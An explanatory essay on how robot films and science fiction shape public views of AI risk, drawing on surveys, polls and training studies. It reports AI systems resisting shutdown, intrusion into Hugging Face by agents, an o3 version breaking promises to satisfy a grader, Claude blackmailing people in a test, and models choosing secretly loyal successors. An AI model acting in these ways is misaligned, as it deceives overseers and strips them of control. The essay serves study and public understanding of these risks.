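Fewer robots rebelled than had human bodies. Of 59 robots that worked as servants or assistants, 49 stayed loyal to their owners. However, the count treats a loyal robot in a forgotten film the same as a famous killer, so it doesn't show which robots audiences remember. It also leaves out Japanese animation. A Royal Society press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat, and notes that Japanese fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools.

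### Why films favour human bodies and disasters

More than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and others attended the project's four workshops in 2017 and 2018. They found that stories about AI in the English-speaking West tend to give machines human bodies and go to extremes of hope or fear.

According to the report, AI in stories often has a human body partly because people regard themselves as the cleverest animals, and so picture other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, in human form. People also imagine machines doing human jobs. In film, the easiest way to put a machine into a drama is to have an actor play it. The report's examples of AI without a body come from books, such as Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent "Minds" govern society. Films can also portray AI without a body, as *Her* (2013) did with an AI that is only a voice, but the AI then has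 no face to show on screen.

Extremes are common because stories need conflict. A film about a perfect world is likely to be dull because little goes wrong in it. Studios also prefer to repeat what has sold before, as Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, has complained. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles found that films about AI repeatedly deal with control and its loss.

The same images then spread to the news because editors short of time choose pictures that readers will recognise. In Britain, articles about AI safety often carry a picture of the Terminator, so people can learn the plot without seeing the film. The workshops mainly collected expert opinion, so they are better evidence of why such stories are common than of how they affect audiences.

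### What people in Britain thought AI was

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK before ChatGPT existed, weighting the results to represent the population. They asked everyone who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 people answered. Of these, 42% gave a plausible definition, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Another 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

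The survey then presented four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. The table shows how many people had heard each idea in the media or in conversation, how many thought it likely to come true, and how many were concerned about it.

| Idea | Had heard it | Thought it likely | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 13% |
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 51% |
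| AI strengthens the country's military | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 30% | 45% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 30% |
| People prefer AI's company to that of other people | 20% | 18% | 51% |
| AI medicine lets people live forever | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 38% |

More people worried about machines replacing them than about machines overpowering them. Cave and colleagues label the idea of more powerful computers "Uprising", but the wording they showed people doesn't mention an attack, so the 30% who thought it likely were not necessarily predicting anything like *The Terminator*. Only 44% had heard the idea, which is surprising given how long such films had been famous. Perhaps many people didn't think of a film plot as a claim about real computers.

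Only 14 people mentioned fiction when describing AI, and two of those mentions were of *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues consider these numbers too small to support a conclusion. People can also pick up an image from a film without naming it. Those who mentioned robots may have been thinking of films, or equally of factory machines or robot vacuum cleaners.

### Imagining a future and expecting it

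People can imagine a disaster in detail without expecting it to happen. To separate imagining from expecting, Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, asked 60 students in Budapest to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked them what they thought would really happen. The students were 19 to 23 years old, and none was taking a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Half were interviewed in 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released, and the other half in 2024–25.

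The students found bad futures easy to describe. About a third just named a well-known work and assumed the interviewer would understand, as in "Like the Matrix!" Only 15 of the 60 students liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it unprompted. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but still felt influenced by it.

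Students usually described good futures more vaguely than bad ones. They hoped for better healthcare, or for robots that would cook and wash the dishes, which would leave society much as it is. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the *imagination gap*. They worry that people who can describe only the futures they want to avoid will struggle to debate which future they want. One remedy they suggest is *backcasting*, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works out the steps that would lead to it.

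The students' expectations were much less dramatic. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and they typically placed its worst scenarios 100 to 200 years away. A few found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI.

Vicsek and Pinter attribute the imagination gap to a shortage of hopeful stories, but interviews alone can't establish this. The study has no comparison group that grew up without these films. Professional writers also find perfect worlds hard to describe, so students might have struggled even if *The Terminator* had never been made. The interviewers' question also mentioned robots, which may have brought films to mind.

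Students in the second group relied less on films and more on their own experience with tools such as ChatGPT. This suggests that familiarity with real AI weakens the influence of fiction, although the two groups were made up of different people.

### Whether audiences mistake fiction for a forecast

Scientists and officials have often blamed science fiction when the public resisted a new technology. Kitzinger (2010), in *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, criticises this as a way of explaining away people's concerns. In Kitzinger's research on biotechnology, most people did not treat films as a simple guide to what would happen.

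*Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) reports on 20 discussion groups in which 133 people in England and Wales talked about genetically modified crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology (the engineering of extremely small structures). Frankenstein came up in about half the groups, but not always as a warning. One participant laughed at the phrase "Franken foods" because it brought to mind monster carrots chasing people down the street. Hughes and Kitzinger conclude that fictional images mattered less than how the news presented a technology, including who was developing it and why.

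Nanotechnology was a partial exception, because fiction was often the first source people could recall on the subject, and sometimes the only one. The same may have been true of AI for many people before 2022, but it no longer is, since they can now use AI and read about it every day.

These findings are about other technologies, but a robotics researcher reports something similar in the World Economic Forum's *Why we don’t always want science fiction technology in the real world* (2015). Participants in that research distinguished fictional robots from real ones, and liked humanlike qualities more in the fictional ones.

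Kitzinger's findings are compatible with the imagination gap. The students in Budapest also knew that the films were fiction, and most didn't expect the future to resemble them. The films gave the students scenes and plots for imagining a disaster, whether or not they believed it would happen.

Surveys that compare people who watch science fiction with people who don't have mixed results. In some, people who watch more of it are more supportive of AI, though this may be because people who already like technology choose to watch more. In another, people who watch more have more reservations about robots. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that fiction's effect on the public depends heavily on context.

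### What explains the level of public concern

Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to a September 2026 poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. In another poll, published in October, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Neither poll shows how many people expect extinction, since people can want safeguards without expecting a disaster.

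Other polls show that opinion of AI has become more negative. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in March 2026 thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Semafor describes a poll by Bentley University and Gallup in which attitudes improved for two years, then worsened.

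Films can't easily explain why opinion improved and then worsened if most people already knew them. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator*. Films might still explain why many people were uneasy to begin with, but people also learned about AI from other sources. In the paper's 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, 40% said they learned about AI from films or TV shows, compared with 42% for TV reports and 45% for social media.

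Ordinary problems with AI are a more plausible explanation for the rise in the March poll than the most dramatic news of 2026, which came too late to explain it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Coxon's resignation post appeared in September. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on polling of more than 10,000 Americans, found that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors, and too little control and regulation. These complaints are about existing AI rather than a robot war, though people don't always know where their opinions come from.

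Using AI doesn't necessarily remove worry about it. In a March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 62% of people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative, compared with 47% of all Americans. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. But in the Rutgers poll, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, nearly the same as the 50% of Americans overall.

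Expert warnings probably contribute to these expectations too. Altmeyer and colleagues cite a 2020 study of social media, which found that warnings from people seen as authorities, such as Stephen Hawking in 2014, spread widely, while news of actual harms, such as a death in a Tesla on autopilot, did not. The study measured what people shared, not what they believed. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment provides better evidence of cause, because they randomly assigned the headlines participants read. But the headlines about existential threats had only a modest effect, and participants gave their ratings soon after reading.

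News and expert warnings are more likely than films to have caused the recent rise in concern, while films better explain what people picture. The influences are hard to separate because a warning may spread further if it resembles a familiar plot. But Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss a real danger because it sounds like science fiction. An experiment could show a robot film to some people and not to others, but it would measure only the effect of one more film on people who already know the story.

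## How robot stories affect which AI problems get attention

Many people get their picture of an AI disaster from films, so it matters which problems films leave out. Robot films often deal with the control problem, but usually after people have lost control. The specification problem is easier to see in stories about magic and obedient servants.

### Film images and the arguments they replace

The table sets four common images beside the worries researchers actually have.

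| Film image | What researchers worry about | Problem the image draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| The machine hates people | It doesn't care about people, who are in the way of its goal | Neither, since a machine without hatred would seem safe |
| The danger is a robot with a human body | The danger is software that can copy itself and act through other computers | Control, but mainly of bodies and weapons |
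| The machine suddenly becomes conscious and rebels | Training produces a goal nobody intended, in a system that may or may not be conscious | Neither, since the goal seems to come from nowhere |
| People and machines fight an open war | People hand over decisions until they can't take them back | Control, but only once it is lost |

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, found that nearly all careful accounts of the danger reject the idea of a hostile robot and focus instead on an AI that is indifferent to people. Such a system could harm people the way a builder harms mice when clearing a field for a car park, without having anything against them. Developers could test a model for hostility, but an indifferent system might behave politely until people got in its way.

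Imagining AI with a human body also misleads people by making clumsy machines look harmless. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no bodies, and as the journalist Matthew Yglesias points out in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, a computer can fire a missile without being able to walk.

Stories about robots that suddenly become conscious draw attention away from how training shapes a model's behavior, which developers can change. One version of o3, for example, learned in training to break its promises to satisfy a grader, and researchers could measure this behavior without knowing whether the model felt anything.

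A gradual handover is hard to film because it has no battle and no villain. The remedies are no more dramatic. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018) lists what AI manifestos call for, including liability law and new ways to measure AI's effects.

### Brooms and laws of robotics

Some stories explain specification very well. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which Disney adapted in *Fantasia* (1940), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water. The broom keeps fetching it until the house floods, because the apprentice never told it how much was enough and has forgotten the word that ends the spell. When he splits the broom with an axe, both halves go on carrying water.

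In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," the flood starts with a badly specified order and becomes a disaster because the apprentice can't stop the broom. Wiener's argument about automation combines the same two problems. Although the story is more than two centuries old, it avoids two of the misleading images in the table, because the broom has no grudge and no sudden awakening.

Isaac Asimov's robot stories are about trying to specify good behaviour in advance. His robots obey three laws, in order of priority:

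1. Don't harm people, or let them come to harm by doing nothing.
2. Obey people, unless this breaks the first law.
3. Protect yourself, unless this breaks either of the other two.

Slow Boring quotes a standard criticism that the ordinary words in Asimov's laws obscure how hard it is to decide how strictly to apply them. A robot that applied the first law strictly would have to prevent even the smallest risk of harm, so it might refuse to let anyone climb a ladder. Applying the law loosely would require human judgement about when to make exceptions, which the laws don't supply.

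The order of the laws creates a control problem too. Suppose a robot nurse believes that a patient will come to harm if it stops watching him. If the hospital tells it to switch itself off, the first law requires it to refuse, even if it is wrong about the patient. The central computer in the film *I, Robot* reasons similarly about humanity as a whole.

Yglesias adds that the laws are politically difficult, because an army that expects to face AI weapons won't program its own with a law against hurting people. He would still welcome a hit film about them, because journalists could then explain to its audience why the laws don't work. Without that explanation, viewers might conclude that a better list of rules would solve the problem.

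### HAL, Skynet and the off switch

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL 9000 turns on the astronauts after learning that they may disconnect it. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the military system Skynet learns so fast that its operators panic and try to shut it down. It fires missiles at Russia, expecting the counterattack to destroy its enemies at home. Each machine has a reason to resist even if it hates no one, because it can't carry out its task while switched off. The same reasoning underlies instrumental convergence.

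The first *Terminator* film gives a different explanation, in which Skynet decides that all people are threats, including those on its own side. Yglesias reads this as a case where an instruction to eliminate threats went wrong, which would make it a failure of specification. Eden instead treats Skynet as the standard example of a malevolent machine. The films spend hours on killer robots but only a few lines on Skynet's motives, so it isn't surprising that people remember the films differently.

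The subtitle analysis found that control is a recurring theme in films about AI. This matched what members of the public had told the Royal Society in discussions of machine learning, where people's feelings about the technology depended on how much control they thought they had over it. Audiences therefore already care about the problem of control.

A film can be about controlling AI without explaining why control is difficult. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an astronaut disconnects HAL by hand, and in *The Terminator*, the heroine crushes the robot in a hydraulic press. In both films, a brave person reaches the machine in time. Researchers worry about a system that predicts an attempt to shut it down and has already copied itself elsewhere, or one that people depend on too much to turn off.

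### The paperclip maximiser

Researchers have their own story, which partly corrects the films. In it, someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. The story leaves out the films' hatred, human body and awakening, so the danger comes only from a badly chosen goal. It closely resembles Bostrom's 2002 example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator.

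*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) covers 824 works about AI and robots, including Bostrom's nonfiction book *Superintelligence*. The study used a language model to recall important decisions made by machines in these works and to generate alternatives, then asked people which decisions they would want. The fictional machines' decisions matched people's wishes only 21.2% of the time. A real model's decisions matched 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% when it was also given a list of rules drawn from science fiction.

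The figure for fiction is low partly because the moments chosen were dramatic ones, since most of the robot servants that Saffari and colleagues counted were loyal. The high figures for real models measure which answers they choose in a quiz. In the paperclip question, the model, like people, approved of stopping to ask its makers for guidance. That answer is reassuring about the model's understanding, but o3 also understood what its makers wanted and still broke its promises.

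The paperclip story distorts the argument in its own ways. It suggests that the danger comes from one foolish instruction that a machine takes literally. Language models can usually tell what people mean, so Thorstad's objection to literal-minded machines applies fully here. The machine in the story also pursues paperclips without limit, whereas many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have stopped once they had a passing grade.

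The largest gap in the paperclip story is why people fail to control the machine. A real paperclip factory would have a manager, a budget and an electricity bill, so somebody would probably notice the problem early. The story assumes a machine too powerful for these checks to matter. Someone who hears only the story could reasonably reply that people would switch the machine off, and would need the separate arguments about shutdown and speed to see why that might fail. The story also involves a single machine and a single mistake, so it doesn't cover an economy in which people slowly become unnecessary.

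### Whether to say "it's like *The Terminator*"

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether to accept or reject the comparison with *The Terminator*. Yglesias argues in Slow Boring for accepting it, because far more people will watch an exciting film than read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He also thinks the second film is right about an important point, that it may be too late to disable a dangerous system once it is running.

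Yglesias thinks the Terminator series is also good on politics. In the second film, the heroine tries to prevent the disaster by destroying the research, but the third reveals that she only delayed it. Rival armies would keep working on such systems even if one laboratory were destroyed, so somebody has to work out how to build them safely. He advises people worried about AI to accept the comparison to the films, then immediately explain that their worry is about Skynet, the AI system that stays mostly off screen, rather than armed androids.

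Opponents doubt that people will remember the second half of that sentence. If they remember only an army of robots, they may think that safety means keeping guns away from machines, or that people could win the war with enough courage. Engineers and officials may also suspect that anyone who mentions the film got the worry from it. The comparison leaves out other dangers, such as a government that uses obedient AI to watch everyone.

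Another problem, according to Eden, is that critics often attack a film's plot and believe they have refuted the scientific argument. Some have even attributed film plots to researchers who had explicitly rejected them. Accepting a comparison to *The Terminator* therefore gives critics an easier target. But rejecting it may confuse people who hear "it's nothing like *The Terminator*" and then a description of a machine that resists shutdown.

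The two sides have partly different audiences in mind. The film gives a stranger at a party a quick idea of the subject, but a minister drafting a law needs to know that the system might be software in a data centre and that the problem could begin with its training. Yglesias himself isn't sure how much public awareness matters.

The argument over comparing AI risk to robot stories has so far relied mostly on anecdotes and intuition, but an experiment could settle some of it. Researchers could give two groups the same short explanation of AI risk, add the comparison for one group, and ask both a week later how the danger arises and what would reduce it. If the group that saw the comparison mentioned robots more often and AI training less often, that would support the comparison's opponents.

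### Ridicule and changes of mind among researchers

Film images could also make researchers embarrassed to work on the subject. Eden records that critics dismissed worries about superintelligence as the "Rapture of the Nerds", and that an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking luddites. A young scientist might well choose another topic to protect their career. But these examples only show the tone of the debate, and nobody has counted the scientists who stayed away. The student who complained to Yglesias that safety wasn't on his classmates' radar was describing ignorance of the subject, not fear of ridicule. Gowers did avoid the subject, but partly for fear of the responsibilities it might bring.

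Yoshua Bengio's change of mind is the best-known case. In BBC News' *Why Terminator*, published in 2019 when a new Terminator film came out, Bengio said that the films didn't fit how researchers built AI systems. He thought superintelligence was very far off, and that there might be fundamental obstacles to far exceeding human intelligence. He said the best systems of the time couldn't even control the body of a mouse. He was more concerned about how people would misuse AI, for example in surveillance and war.

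In May 2023 Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and he went on to lead the *International AI Safety Report*. His reasons for dismissing the risk in 2019 were mostly about what AI could do, rather than about robot films, and they became much weaker as AI improved. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, gave the BBC a similar reason, also unrelated to films, for dismissing machines that escape human "control and specification". He said AI progress still came from narrow skills in controlled settings.

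Fiction may also draw people towards the field. *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study based on interviews with 20 AI researchers in Britain, identified six areas in which literature plays a role, including research focus, career choice and ethical thinking. LSE (2022) cautions in an article about the study that claims of direct influence are very rare and are often apocryphal, or at least less clear-cut than they seem. Twenty interviews can show what kinds of influence exist, but not how many researchers chose alignment over another subject because of a novel.

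### Autonomous weapons and public money

Officials have openly referred to the films in debates about weapons. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) describes how General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American armed forces, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum". Selva asked how people would know what was in the mind of an intelligent machine that could kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if badly.

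The same film led the two men to different problems. Selva's question concerns specification and control, since nobody can safely direct a weapon without knowing its goal. Work's question concerns competition, and an official who took it seriously might build faster weapons and leave Selva's question for later.

Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators draws attention away from duller uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence and helping to choose targets. The company Palantir has said its software informs targeting decisions in Ukraine. A person may still approve each strike, but the software affects which targets that person sees. This is closer to a gradual handover of decisions to software than to a robot uprising, and a rule against killer robots might not cover it.

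Some members of the public say that fiction affects their views on regulating AI weapons. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 500 people in each of four countries. Asked whether popular culture had influenced their thinking on the issue, 57% of respondents in India and 51% in the United States said yes, while 51% in Japan were unsure. The survey also found that stories about smarter weapons had influenced people more than stories about a machine uprising. However, people often don't know where their opinions come from, and the survey wasn't designed to establish cause.

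The largest claims about the effects of robot stories have the weakest evidence. The Royal Society's report warns that misleading stories can lead to bad regulation and send research money to the wrong fields, but it gives no measurements of either effect for AI. It also notes that some participants in its workshops thought frightening images of nuclear power had helped engineers build safety into their work.

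Fiction can influence spending decisions. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary during the COVID-19 pandemic, has said that the film *Contagion* influenced how he ordered vaccines. But there is no good evidence that robot stories have moved research effort or funding towards control, away from specification, or away from AI safety altogether. Researchers could look for changes in grant applications after major films, though they would have to separate a film's effect from that of the AI news that led a studio to make it.

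### When AI learns from the stories

Language models are trained on text that includes stories about AI. If a model learns from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave, it learns a role that its developers never chose, and fiction becomes part of the specification problem itself.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI has this effect. They trained four versions of a language model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most text about AI, including mentions of characters such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

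The models then answered thousands of questions, each with one safe option and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Questions they didn't cover |
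|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples made far more difference than bad ones. They also did more than removing text about AI, perhaps because the documents often described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it, and a model trained without text about AI had no such example to learn from. The benefit lasted through later training in following instructions and behaving safely. After that training, with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model that had read good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text.

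These results don't show that science fiction caused the 45%, because the filter also removed news and safety research, and the added documents also included research papers and news articles. When Tice and colleagues tried stories alone, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion, the results were much worse than with the targeted documents. This may be because most of a novel is plot and scenery, or because the targeted documents resembled the test questions. The models were also too small for realistic tests in which they act as agents.

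Anthropic has made a stronger claim, that science fiction probably contributed to Claude's blackmailing people in the company's 2025 experiment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think Claude's safety training contained too few examples of an AI using tools, so Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

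The researchers then trained models on new stories about AI systems with good values, none aimed at blackmail. A large set of these stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Stories can therefore help, at least in larger models and when the stories explain a character's reasons. But a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas, cut the average rate on three such tests from 22% to about 1%.

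Improving a model's behavior with good stories doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed fictional stories, but the company's statement, quoted in the article, refers more broadly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which would include news reports and warnings from safety researchers.

The effect could grow as AI improves. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes Evan Hubinger's concern that models may behave much worse once they start to think of themselves as superhuman AI, because the text they learn from is more negative about such systems. To find out how much fiction contributes, researchers would have to remove only the science fiction from a model's training text, keep the news and safety research, and see whether the model behaves better.
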